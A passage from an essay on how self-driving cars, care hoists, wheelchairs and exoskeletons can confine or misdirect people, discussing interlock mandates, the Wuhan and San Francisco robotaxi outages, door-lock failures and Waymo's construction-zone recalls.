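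Fossa considers letting passengers set route preferences, but he notes that preferences change with circumstances. A woman who normally avoids a neighbourhood may want to go straight through it on the way to hospital. A detour around the neighbourhood restricts her freedom of movement only if the detour is long and she is asking for the direct road.

Remote staff mostly matter when something unusual happens. The Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* describes a man who fell asleep in a Waymo on a six-minute trip. A remote assistant tried to wake him through the speakers and then called 911, and firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after the trip ended. A taxi driver would have shaken him awake. Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, and only about 3% of them ended with a trip to hospital. Calling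 911 isn't really paternalism, because a sleeping man hasn't made a decision that staff could overrule. It would be different if staff kept the doors locked on a passenger who was awake and wanted to leave.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The clearest example of a legal override is the alcohol interlock, a device that the driver blows into and that stops the car from starting if it detects too much alcohol. US states use interlocks mainly for people with drink-driving convictions, and the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), considers them effective for that group. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires only that new vehicles have a standard interface for fitting an interlock later.

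Congress set a much broader requirement in Section 24220 of the 2021 infrastructure law, which requires NHTSA to write a standard for all new passenger vehicles. The standard would require cars to detect impairment "passively", meaning without the driver doing anything, and then prevent or limit driving. Cars could detect it by monitoring how the person drives, by measuring blood alcohol, or both.

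The final rule was due in November 2024, with a possible extension of up to three years. NHTSA's February 2026 report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, gives no date for it. As of 24 October, the agency had not formally proposed a rule, according to Blaze Media's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), so carmakers don't have to install anything yet. *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (Hughes, 2026) rejects the popular claim that the government will be able to turn off cars remotely in 2027. Blaze Media opposes the mandate but agrees that it creates no remote switch for the police.

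The mandate still has political support. The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers* reports that the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 in January against removing its funding, although a separate bill would repeal it. Supporters point to drunk-driving deaths. NHTSA counted 12,429 deaths in 2023 in crashes where at least one driver was over the usual US alcohol limit. Thomas Massie, the congressman who led the effort to defund the mandate, gives the example of a mother who swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet, and whose car then classifies her as impaired and shuts down.

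Whether Massie's example would be rare depends on the detector's error rate. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of drunk driving. A detector that was right 99.9% of the time, for drunk and sober drivers alike, would catch nearly all of those episodes, but it would also stop 0.1% of the sober trips, or about 227 million. Nearly two in three of the drivers it stopped would be sober. NHTSA gives a lower figure of "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both sober drivers stopped and drunk drivers missed, but doesn't show its calculation. It may assume that people who have drunk nothing rarely trigger the sensor. The agency knows of no technology that comes close to 99.9% accuracy.

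NHTSA's two reviews in 2024 found some promising devices but none on the market that was both accurate and passive. Mothers Against Drunk Driving's *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) says the technology already exists. That is true of prototypes, but a mandate requires technology that works in every new car.

The risk of an override also depends on when it happens. Preventing a parked car from moving is fairly safe, although it could strand a sober driver who lives miles from a bus stop. NHTSA warns that stopping a moving car in its lane could have serious unintended consequences.

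European law has so far been gentler about speed. Since July 2024, every new car sold in the EU has had to include intelligent speed assistance, which uses cameras and digital maps to work out the speed limit. The detailed rules allow four types: a warning sound, a vibration, feedback through the accelerator pedal, or speed control (European Union, 2023). Speed control cuts engine power at the limit, but the driver can override it by pressing the pedal harder, according to the European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for such systems (ETSC, *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*).

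The regulation requires cars to allow this override. The system must not affect the driver's ability to exceed the speed limit it displays, and the driver must be able to switch it off, though it comes back on the next time the car starts. Drivers must also be able to override automatic emergency braking and emergency lane-keeping. The American statute, as NHTSA quotes it, does not give a right to override to drivers whom the car classifies as impaired.

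The European Commission is studying a system for about 2030 that would slow speeding cars automatically. Jacobs reports in *EU wants to introduce system that automatically slows speeding cars* that the plan is only exploratory and that drivers could still speed up briefly in an emergency. Infobae's *Bruselas estudia un sistema de control que frenaría el coche* (2026) cites tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-research organisation, which put the accuracy of current systems between 74.3% and 90.3%. They make mistakes on slip roads, at out-of-date roadworks signs and where one road runs beside another. A wrong reading now produces an annoying beep, but with automatic slowing it could make a car brake on a fast road because of the limit on the street next to it. The Commission has to report on the accuracy of speed assistance by July 2027, which would be a sensible time to decide on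 automatic slowing.

Other rules are being delayed or loosened. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that at the end of November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying the US deadline for stronger automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. In the EU, heavier commercial vehicles already have speed limiters that drivers can't override. *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that European Parliament committees voted in November to exempt some electric vans from these limiters.

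Governments can also direct robotaxis through the companies that run them. Under California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, emergency officials can send an operator a message marking out an area, and the operator must tell its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes. This provision took effect in July 2026. The same month, according to the Los Angeles Times, NHTSA wrote to operators about cars that had driven through emergency scenes and obstructed ambulances, so there is good reason for such a power.

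Still, the order affects passengers as well as cars. A robotaxi passenger going to collect a child from a house inside the area may only notice the car turning round, whereas a human driver at a police cordon can explain the trip to an officer, or park and walk. Officials could also use the power to keep robotaxis away from a lawful protest, which would make it hard for people who depend on robotaxis to get there.

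### Whom an override protects

A car that won't start for a drunk driver protects him and everyone he might hit. In most years, more than half of the people killed in American drunk-driving crashes are the drunk drivers themselves. But protecting pedestrians and other drivers is enough to justify the override. If its only purpose were to save the drunk driver, it would be paternalistic, and a liberal might object. A car that wouldn't move until a lone driver fastened his seat belt would be almost purely paternalistic.

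This distinction is the starting point for the argument that governments should eventually ban human driving. Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, argue roughly as follows:

1. People may have a right to risk their own lives, but they have a much weaker right to impose risks on others who haven't consented.
2. Driving imposes such risks, and the public resents any that aren't reasonably necessary for getting around. This is why people support drink-driving laws.
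3. Once driverless cars endanger other people less than human drivers do, the extra risk of driving by hand is no longer necessary for getting around.
4. Driving by hand is then wrong for the same reason that drunk driving is wrong.
5. The law should therefore prohibit it.

The first premise leaves people free to risk their own lives, so the argument isn't paternalistic, and only risks to others count. If driverless cars protected their occupants better but hit just as many cyclists, Sparrow and Howard would have no case for a ban.

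The second premise is vulnerable. Sparrow and Howard admit that the law tolerates much more risk than it has to, since lower speed limits would save lives. They also consider the objection that the public has never demanded compulsory speed limiters, and they answer that drivers see a limiter as a loss but a driverless car as an improvement. That may predict public opinion correctly, but it doesn't show that the two risks differ morally. When EU legislators required speed assistance, they deliberately left drivers able to speed. Either they should have required a limiter with no override, or some avoidable risk to others is acceptable to keep a human in control. The example isn't decisive, because drivers also need an override for safety when the system misreads a limit.

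The third premise raises the question of which human drivers to compare the cars with. Young and reckless drivers cause a large share of fatal crashes, so a driverless car could be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than most drivers. Suppose nine careful drivers cause one crash each over some period and a reckless tenth causes 11, so the average is 2. A driverless car that would cause 1.5 crashes is safer than that average. If all ten people switch to one, the total falls from 20 to 15. If only the reckless driver switches, it falls to 10.5.

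At this stage, taking away the reckless driver's licence would save more people than a general ban on human driving, provided the authorities could identify him in time. Sparrow and Howard note that someone with a Kantian view of ethics might want to wait until driverless cars are better than the best human drivers, not just the average one. They expect engineers to close that gap quickly. If they are right, this objection justifies only a delay.

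Few people propose banning all human driving at once, which makes the step from calling it wrong to making it illegal smaller than it sounds. In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, Bhargava and Berkey (2016) also compare driving by hand with driving drunk, but they defend a ban on making, selling and buying new conventional cars. They argue that the main reasons for compulsory vaccination would also support this ban. Sparrow and Howard think an outright ban on human driving is politically unlikely, since people keep their cars for about a decade and some love driving them. They expect laws against manual controls in new cars, or against driving a car by hand if it can drive itself.

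Courts might discourage manual driving before any law bans it. Someone hurt by a human driver could argue that the driver was negligent to drive manually when the car had a safer system. A victim could also sue the manufacturer for offering manual control. In late 2026 neither argument would succeed in most places, because robotaxis serve only certain cities and most people can't yet buy a car that drives itself everywhere they need to go.

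### Replies from autonomy

A ban on human driving would take away people's control over their own movements, but Fossa's work, which isn't a response to Sparrow and Howard, shows that full automation can also support people's freedom. A 2020 report by European experts says that automated cars should support both people's capacity to decide about their movements and their freedom to pursue their own idea of a good life. Fossa argues that these aims call for different cars. Someone who wants to make decisions in traffic needs a car that shares control with its driver. Full automation frees up people's travelling time and lets people who currently can't drive, including many disabled people, older people and children, travel alone.

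But a blind woman can take a robotaxi to work without the state stopping her neighbour from driving. The autonomy she gains is a reason to make driverless cars available, and only a weak reason to ban human driving. A ban might help her a little if human drivers make the roads harder for driverless cars to handle, as Sparrow and Howard believe they do.

A ban on human driving would also make more people depend on driverless cars, so refusing someone a trip would more often restrict their movement. If a man can't legally drive his own car and there is no bus, a robotaxi company can keep him at home by closing his account. An official who can order cars out of an area would have similar power over everyone there. Fossa also mentions the risk that governments will use location data to track people's journeys.

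This suggests that a ban on human driving would need conditions, such as a duty on companies to carry people, a quick appeal against refusals, and strict limits on who can close an area to cars. It doesn't refute Sparrow and Howard, because it doesn't make human driving any safer for cyclists.

### A passenger who wants to get out on a motorway

Suppose a man alone in a robotaxi on a motorway, travelling at 100 km/h, says he wants to get out at once. The next exit is five kilometres, or three minutes, away. The car could stop in its lane, pull onto the hard shoulder, take the exit or carry on to his original destination.

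Stopping in the lane would endanger everyone behind, so the car can refuse without paternalism. Refusing to stop on the hard shoulder is harder to justify. A stationary car there is still a hazard to others, but the man would face most of the danger, on foot beside fast traffic. Refusing for his sake is paternalistic, and he may understand the danger well. Still, a three-minute wait for the next exit is very little to ask of him, and he may be panicking. If the exit were 30 kilometres away, he would have to wait 18 minutes, and the case for overruling him would be much weaker.

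Nothing justifies continuing to the original destination. The man has decided that the trip should end, and that it should end right here. The car can cancel the original route immediately and delay stopping until it reaches a safe place. It should also tell him where it will stop and how long that will take, because otherwise he can't tell whether it is heading for an exit or still driving to the original destination.

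A human taxi driver is in much the same position. Britain's Highway Code forbids drivers to stop on a motorway or drop anyone off there, except in an emergency, and California has similar rules for freeways. So the driver must usually refuse to stop, but this gives him no right to keep the passenger after the exit. If he deliberately drove past one safe stopping place after another, he would risk a claim for false imprisonment.

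A robotaxi company might try to defend such a car with the case of Herd, the miner who had to wait for the lift. Viscount Haldane, one of the judges, compared him to a passenger on an express train, who can't insist on getting out when it halts at a signal. The passenger boarded on the understanding that he would stay until the station. But people don't normally hire taxis on those terms, and robotaxi operators don't seem to impose them. Waymo's riders can ask to end the trip early, and the car then looks for a safe place to pull over.

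Robotaxis differ most from taxis in an emergency. A taxi driver who sees a passenger struggling to breathe can legally pull onto the hard shoulder at once. A robotaxi passenger may have to explain the problem to someone far away. Waymo's riders can reach support staff through a tablet in the car, and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has an emergency call button above the seats. If a passenger says he can't breathe, the person who answers should believe him, because a needless stop on the shoulder is a much smaller mistake than leaving him without help. Some people would lie to get out sooner, and each false alarm would put other drivers at some risk. Railways have long had this problem with emergency handles, and they let any passenger pull one but fine those who had no good reason.

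## When the restriction is a malfunction

A machine malfunctions when it departs from what its designers specified, as when a car door jams. A robotaxi programmed not to stop on a motorway is working as specified when it keeps driving, even if this angers the passenger.

Designers also specify what a machine should do after a failure, and often it should stop. A lathe that has stopped turning can't cut anyone, and switching off the motor is simple enough to work even when the control software has crashed. Similarly, if a self-driving car's laser scanner fails, its software can no longer predict the surrounding traffic reliably, and driving on would endanger other people. So the car makes a safe stop, usually with its hazard lights on. Engineers call this stopped state a minimal risk condition. If the steering and enough of the sensors still work, the car may be able to reach a hard shoulder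 first. Otherwise it may have to brake where it is.

Stopping a machine can trap a person who needs it to move before they can leave, such as a passenger in a self-driving car on an elevated road or a patient hanging in the sling of a hoist. A factory worker, by contrast, can walk away from a robot arm that has stopped.

### The Wuhan outage

Many of the hundreds of Apollo Go robotaxis that Baidu had in Wuhan, in central China, stopped in traffic on the evening of 31 March 2026. The police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. (Financial News, 2026). A traffic officer quoted in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* said at least 100 cars had stopped. The police reported no injuries, but videos showed other vehicles hitting some of the stopped cars from behind (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*).

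One passenger got out fairly easily. His car turned a corner and stopped, and the screen displayed an instruction to stay inside with his seat belt on because staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes he pressed the SOS button. An agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and offered him a refund. He then opened the door with its button and walked away. His account appears in *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news site 金融科技日报.

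Other passengers were stranded in the middle lane of an elevated ring road without traffic lights, with vehicles passing on both sides. Some were afraid to get out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*. Lu Guanggu told Wang that his 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Customer service didn't answer his calls, and a recorded voice in the car first mentioned a "network issue" after half an hour. His doors would also open, but he stayed inside because of the traffic. He later received two free rides and two vouchers worth 20 yuan (about three dollars) each. Another passenger said the system repeatedly cut off his emergency calls and that he called the company's hotline more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

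A passenger can be confined in a car with unlocked doors if getting out means crossing two lanes of fast traffic on foot at night. Similarly, under American false imprisonment law, an exit that would put someone in serious danger doesn't count as a way out, although a passenger in Wuhan would still have had to prove intent. The safe stop moved much of the risk from people outside the car to the person inside, but it didn't fully protect the people outside, some of whom drove into the stopped cars.

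The cause is still officially unknown. The police spoke only of a "system failure". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's servers than suffered a fault in their driving software. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states as fact that the cars lost their connection and that this triggered the stop, but names no source. Lu's experience fits the theory. His car pulled off the main carriageway once the SOS system responded, so it could evidently still steer and drive, and it may have been waiting for an instruction.

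On 2 April, a city transport official promised to publish the findings. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reports that by 23 July neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause. According to 金融科技日报, Baidu still hadn't done so by early September, although Apollo Go had resumed service in some outer districts of Wuhan in August. Meanwhile, regulators had stopped issuing new robotaxi licences, reviewed the whole industry and started issuing licences again. Without a published cause, outsiders can't tell whether Baidu has fixed the fault or is just running fewer cars on easier roads.

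The Wuhan incident counts as a malfunction of the robotaxi service, even if every car followed its program. If the lost-connection theory is right, the cars did what Baidu's engineers had programmed them to do, which was to stop when they lost contact. But the service also includes servers, a data link and a help line, and at least one of these failed. The engineers presumably planned for a brief stop followed by quick help, not for someone to sit on an elevated road for two hours.

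### San Francisco's dark traffic lights

The blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 is harder to classify. A substation fire cut power to about a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car asks remote staff to confirm that it has judged the junction correctly and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

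A queue like this can grow very quickly. Waymo told city supervisors that about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for its whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. The other numbers in this example are made up. Suppose each request takes two minutes, so the staff can answer 35 a minute. If 1,000 cars each need help after every hour of driving, the staff receive about 16 requests a minute and answer almost immediately. In a blackout, the same cars might each need help after every ten minutes of driving. If the staff could still answer immediately, they would receive more than 80 requests a minute. At 35 a minute, they take nearly 29 minutes to answer all 1,000 cars once. Each car spends ten of those minutes driving and about 19 standing still, so roughly 650 working cars are stationary at any moment.

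Waymo later reported 1,593 "stoppage events" to California's regulator, after its lawyer had tried to keep the number secret as commercially sensitive. According to CBS News, there were 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections, and the Los Angeles Times' report on sleeping passengers says that more than 60 cars had to be moved. At 5:46 p.m., the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of the cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (Mass Transit, 2026) reports that the company paused its service at six o'clock. Passengers got much less attention than traffic, although *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars freezing mid-ride.

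CBS News gives a different explanation, that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with Waymo. Both explanations could be true on different streets, but a car with no connection can't have joined the queue. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and he blamed regulators for requiring one.

If Waymo's account is right, the cars operated as programmed, and the weakness was a checking procedure that the company had designed for an early, smaller fleet. But 世界新聞網's *停電應變失靈 Waymo認車隊停擺1600次* reports that Waymo's public policy manager admitted at the hearing that the company hadn't met its own standards during the blackout. By those standards, the service as a whole malfunctioned, even if no individual car did.

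Waymo updated the cars to cross dark junctions "more decisively", according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). This reduces requests by letting the cars make more decisions without help, so mistakes in those decisions matter more. The update didn't end the stalls. After Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on 4 July 2026, the mayor asked California for tougher rules, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

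### A car that kept going

A faulty car can also confine someone by failing to stop. In a case that became public in January 2025, a Waymo taking Mike Johns to the airport in Arizona circled a car park eight times, by his count. He filmed himself asking a support agent to stop the car. Waymo said that it didn't charge him, that the circling delayed him by just over five minutes and that a software update had fixed the problem.

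The car circled for only five minutes, and the passenger reportedly still caught his flight. But he had no way of knowing at the time how long it would last, and he couldn't safely get out of the moving car. The public explanation doesn't show whether a program failed to do what its designers specified or the planner misjudged the car park, which would be faulty reasoning, but either would have felt the same to him.

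### Doors and power cuts

Some electric locks, which locksmiths call fail-safe, need power to stay locked, so they unlock when the power fails. One common type uses an electromagnet to hold a steel plate on the door. Other locks, called fail-secure, need power to unlock and stay locked without it.

In a dementia unit, a fail-safe front door, which unlocks when the power fails, could let a confused resident walk out into the snow, but a door that stayed locked could trap everyone in a fire. Fire rules therefore generally favour exits that people can open without power, so staff have to watch the door during an outage.

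On most buildings, a fail-secure lock keeps people out but still lets them leave by turning a mechanical handle on the inside. When hackers attacked an Austrian hotel, they stopped it from programming new key cards, but guests could still open their doors from inside, according to the hotel's manager. The manager was correcting reports in newspapers around the world in January 2017 that the hackers had locked guests into their rooms.

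Many electric cars have replaced the mechanical link between handle and latch with a button, a wire and a small motor. If the low-voltage battery dies, the button stops working and the latch stays shut unless the car also has a mechanical release. In September 2025, American regulators opened an investigation into about 174,000 Tesla Model Y cars from 2021, after nine reports that outside handles had stopped working. In several cases the parents were outside while their children were in the back, and four owners broke a window to get in. These cars have a mechanical release for the front doors, but a small child strapped into the back can't reach it and probably wouldn't know what it was for.

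A crash can knock out a car's electrical system just when people most need to get out, and a door button that stops working then can be fatal. In December 2025, Bloomberg counted at least 15 deaths over about a decade in crashes where people couldn't open the doors of a Tesla that had caught fire. Some of those who died may already have been unconscious or fatally injured, so the count doesn't show how many would have lived if the doors had opened.

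Robotaxi doors also involve software and remote staff. Estado de Minas' *Passageira fica presa em táxi que dirige sozinho* describes a Waymo passenger in San Francisco who arrived at her destination and couldn't open the door from inside. A support agent asked over the speaker whether she had pulled the handle twice. She had, so the agent unlocked the door remotely and she got out. The evidence is her own video, and she said Waymo never explained the fault to her.

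Remote unlocking worked, so the connection to Waymo and the part that released the lock were apparently fine, and the fault was probably in the handle or the software that responds to it. In Wuhan, the doors worked but contact with the company often failed. If a car's doors and its contact with the company both failed, the passenger would need a mechanical release or someone outside with the right tools. Tom Dwiggins, the fire chief of an Arizona suburb that Waymo serves, told the Los Angeles Times that his crews can't look up each company's method for opening doors on the way to an emergency.

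### Hoists, wheelchairs and walking suits

Most care equipment has no planner, but it can trap people just as firmly when it fails. If the motor of a patient hoist fails halfway through a lift, the person is left hanging in the sling. Dropping the person would be worse, so designers make the hoist hold its position. They usually also provide a manual way to lower the person, but a carer has to know how to use it.

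A powered wheelchair has a similar safeguard. Springs usually apply its brakes, and electric current releases them. If the chair loses power, the brakes keep it from rolling down a slope, but they also strand the person in it. Someone can usually disengage the motors with a lever and push the chair, but the person sitting in it often can't reach the lever, and the chair may weigh well over 100 kilograms. Faults can also move people against their will. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration told wheelchair makers to warn users that radio interference could release the brakes or set a chair moving by itself.

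A wheelchair breakdown can last much longer than a robotaxi stop. The US PIRG Education Fund, which campaigns for the right to repair, surveyed wheelchair users in 2022, and more than half said they typically waited at least four weeks for a repair. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. Even so, a month without a wheelchair can confine someone to a few rooms, and perhaps to bed.

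Wearable robots can strand people in the same way. Michael Straight, a former jockey who is paralysed from the waist down, walked with the help of a motorised exoskeleton that cost about $100,000. In 2024 a minor wiring fault in its watch-like controller stopped it working. The manufacturer at first declined to repair it because the suit was more than five years old, and he went about two months without walking before press coverage changed the company's mind. The manufacturer's decision accounted for most of that time, which is a reason to record how long a restriction lasts separately from what first caused it.

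There are few public records of such faults in care robots that choose their own movements, partly because few of these robots are in use. When one blocks a corridor, a carer usually pushes it aside and may not write anything down. Official reporting of medical-device faults also focuses on death and serious injury, so it may leave out a broken hoist that strands a resident for an afternoon. The lack of recorded cases is therefore weak evidence that such faults are rare.

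### One fault, many people

Any of these machines could keep someone in place without deciding to. A wheelchair brake has no information about the person in the chair, and a car waiting for a signal from its server would wait the same way if it were empty. If a lost connection trapped the passengers in Wuhan, improving how the machine reasons about people wouldn't have released them.

The care faults above each held one person, whereas the failures in Wuhan and San Francisco affected many cars at once because the cars shared servers, staff or a power grid. Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggest that the "safe stop" may not have allowed for a failure on that scale. As more care equipment depends on the internet, it could become vulnerable in the same way. When Amazon's cloud service failed in October 2025, owners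 of Eight Sleep beds complained that their beds were stuck at an incline or overheating. Someone who can't climb out of a tilted bed could be stuck there if a carer has to lower the bed before moving them.

Average failure rates hide the danger of many cars stalling at once. Two fleets of 500 robotaxis could both average half a stall per evening. In the first, each car has its own 1-in-1,000 chance of stalling on any evening, so about one car stalls every two evenings. In the second, cars never stall separately, but each evening there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a server fault stops all 500. Ten recovery crews that need 30 minutes per car would easily cope with the first fleet. After a server fault in the second, they would need 25 hours to clear all 500 cars.

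Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Extra staff would have shortened the queue in San Francisco. They would have helped much less in Wuhan if the cars had lost their connection, because staff couldn't have sent them instructions. A car that loses its connection must be able to drive itself to a place where its passenger can safely open the door.

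## When the machine works but reasons badly

A self-driving car with working sensors, sound brakes and a good connection can still take its passengers somewhere they don't want to go. Its software may misinterpret the road ahead, or interpret it correctly and then select a bad action. Replacing a part won't fix this, because every part worked as designed.

### Three errors at one doorway

A planner relies on an estimate of the current situation, a prediction of what each action will lead to, and a rating of how bad each outcome would be. The cost formula from earlier can show all three if it includes the situation, s:

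C(a) = Σ p(s) × p(o | a, s) × c(o)

The sum now runs over every possible situation as well as every outcome. The term p(s) is the probability, given the sensor data, that the situation is s. The predicted probability of each outcome now depends on the situation as well as the action.

An error in any of these terms could make the pill robot block the woman who wants to see her neighbour. The earlier ratings were 100 for a fall and 1 for standing in her way. With those ratings and the real risks for a steady walker, stepping aside has an expected harm of 0.8 and blocking her has 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so the robot should let her through.

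It might block her anyway because it misreads the scene. If the software mistakes her umbrella for a walking stick, it may put her chance of falling at 4%, which raises the expected penalty for stepping aside to 4. Or it might identify the umbrella correctly but mispredict what she will do. If it predicts that she will take the stairs, when she always takes the lift, it may reach the same 4%. It could also get both right but weigh its goals wrongly. If the makers had set the penalty for standing in her way at only 0.2, the total for blocking her would be 0.7, slightly less than the 0.8 for stepping aside, and the robot would stay where it was.

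In each case, the woman would see the same robot in the same doorway. An engineer with good records from the robot could find and correct the imaginary stick or the wrong route. The rating of 0.2 is harder to correct, because no measurement can show that it is wrong. Someone has to decide how much an evening with a neighbour matters compared with a small risk of a fall.

### Robotaxis in construction zones

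In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis that could drive on freeways without a human driver, because in some circumstances they could enter a freeway construction zone and drive through it at speed. In the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave two causes that could apply alone or together. The software could misread the scene by failing to recognise the construction zone, or weigh its goals wrongly by "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards".

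Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* reports at least 13 incidents from the filing, six in Phoenix and seven around San Francisco. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing off a lane and into lanes where work was going on. Each of these seven cars may have missed the cones, or it may have detected them but driven through because its software rated the merging traffic beside it as the worse hazard. Waymo gives both causes but doesn't specify which applied to which car.

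Twelve of the 13 incidents happened on two days, perhaps because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure. Waymo says its cars safely pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026). Over the 38 days from the first incident to the last, that would be about 380,000 safe passages, or one known failure in roughly 29,000. But the 10,000 presumably includes roadworks on city streets, so the failure rate on freeways was probably higher.

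Elliot Slade and his fiancée were probably in one of the seven Bay Area cars. They were going home from San Mateo to San Francisco's Mission District. ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) reports that the car reached the roadworks on Highway 101 about five minutes into the trip. Slade described what happened next in CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*. The car had trouble merging where the lanes came together. The couple expected it to pull over, but it accelerated down the construction lane, past signs and lights, with police in the distance.

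Slade says this lasted about 20 seconds at 70 mph, which would be about 600 metres. Nobody at Waymo picked up, and the passengers couldn't take over or open the door. The car eventually left the freeway and stopped in a residential neighbourhood, where a Waymo representative came on the line and asked whether they wanted to continue. Slade said they wanted to get out.

The car carried the couple where they didn't want to go and kept them inside, because nobody can get out of a car at 70 mph even if the doors are unlocked. The software only had to misjudge the road for this to happen, without making any decision about the couple. The restriction was short, but Slade thought they were going to die.

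Besides the software, a human decision may have contributed. According to SFist, a second video posted by Slade shows that a remote operator had taken over before the car sped up. Waymo doesn't mention any such decision in the recall filing.

Waymo finished updating the cars' software by 29 June. The update was meant to address both causes by improving how the cars recognise construction zones and giving those zones more priority over other freeway hazards. It also made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. That seems sensible even on fairly weak evidence, because slowing down does little harm if there is no construction zone.

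The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it also restricted its freeway service elsewhere. The ban will stay until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

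The Interstate 280 incident looks like a failure to predict people. A human driver who sees patrol cars holding back a whole carriageway understands that the officers want everyone to stay behind them. Software could detect the same cars accurately but still treat them as slow traffic to overtake. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo issued another recall on 20 November, covering closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs the traffic.

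Two other recalls involved cars that detected something important but chose the wrong action. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo wrote that on faster roads its cars might detect a flooded lane they couldn't get through and slow down without stopping. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars stopped for a school bus and then set off while its lights were still flashing. In the same filing, Waymo mentions features designed to keep its cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles. Perhaps the software gave too much weight to clearing the road when it should have waited.

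### The man in front of the car

Waymo's cars won't drive if a person is too close. In January 2026, this rule left Doug Fulop and two other passengers stuck inside a Waymo in San Francisco while a man attacked it. The man punched the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill the passengers for giving money to a robot, according to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack*, which reprints a New York Times report.

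The passengers called 911 and Waymo's support line. Waymo's staff stayed on the phone but said they wouldn't direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that the passengers would be fine with the doors locked. Getting out didn't seem safe because the man was trying to open the doors. After about six minutes, bystanders began cheering him on, which distracted him, and he moved far enough away for the car to drive off. A police report supported Fulop's account.

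The attacker was the main reason the passengers couldn't leave, and the locked doors protected them. But the car also kept them there by not driving away, which a taxi driver probably would have done. The car was working as its designers intended when it detected a man close by and stayed still.

Waymo had decided that its cars shouldn't move near a person, and its staff stuck to that decision after the passengers told them about the attack. By then the restriction was at least partly by design, so the incident isn't a clear case of faulty reasoning either. The designers were presumably thinking of ordinary pedestrians when they wrote the rule, and the error was to apply it unchanged to someone who was threatening the passengers.

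A rule like this is a constraint, which has the same effect as an infinite penalty for moving while someone is near. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that staying put carries a 5% chance that the man breaks in and badly injures someone, a harm we rate at 1,000. Creeping away carries a 10% chance of bruising him, which we rate at 50. The expected harm is 50 for staying and 5 for leaving, but the car stays, and it would stay even if the man were certain to break in.

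There are good reasons for such a rule. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) asks whether the car should have tried to get away even if it might have hit the man or a pedestrian. The software would have to distinguish an attacker from a drunk leaning on the bonnet, or from a man banging on the window because a child has fallen behind the car, and a mistake could kill someone. In Fulop's case, a crowd was also nearby.

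Some passengers prefer a car that doesn't react. Five men on e-bikes surrounded a Waymo carrying Anders Sorman-Nilsson in Los Angeles, banged on the windows and demanded that he open up. They gave up after about five minutes. He told the New York Times that he felt safe because a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet.

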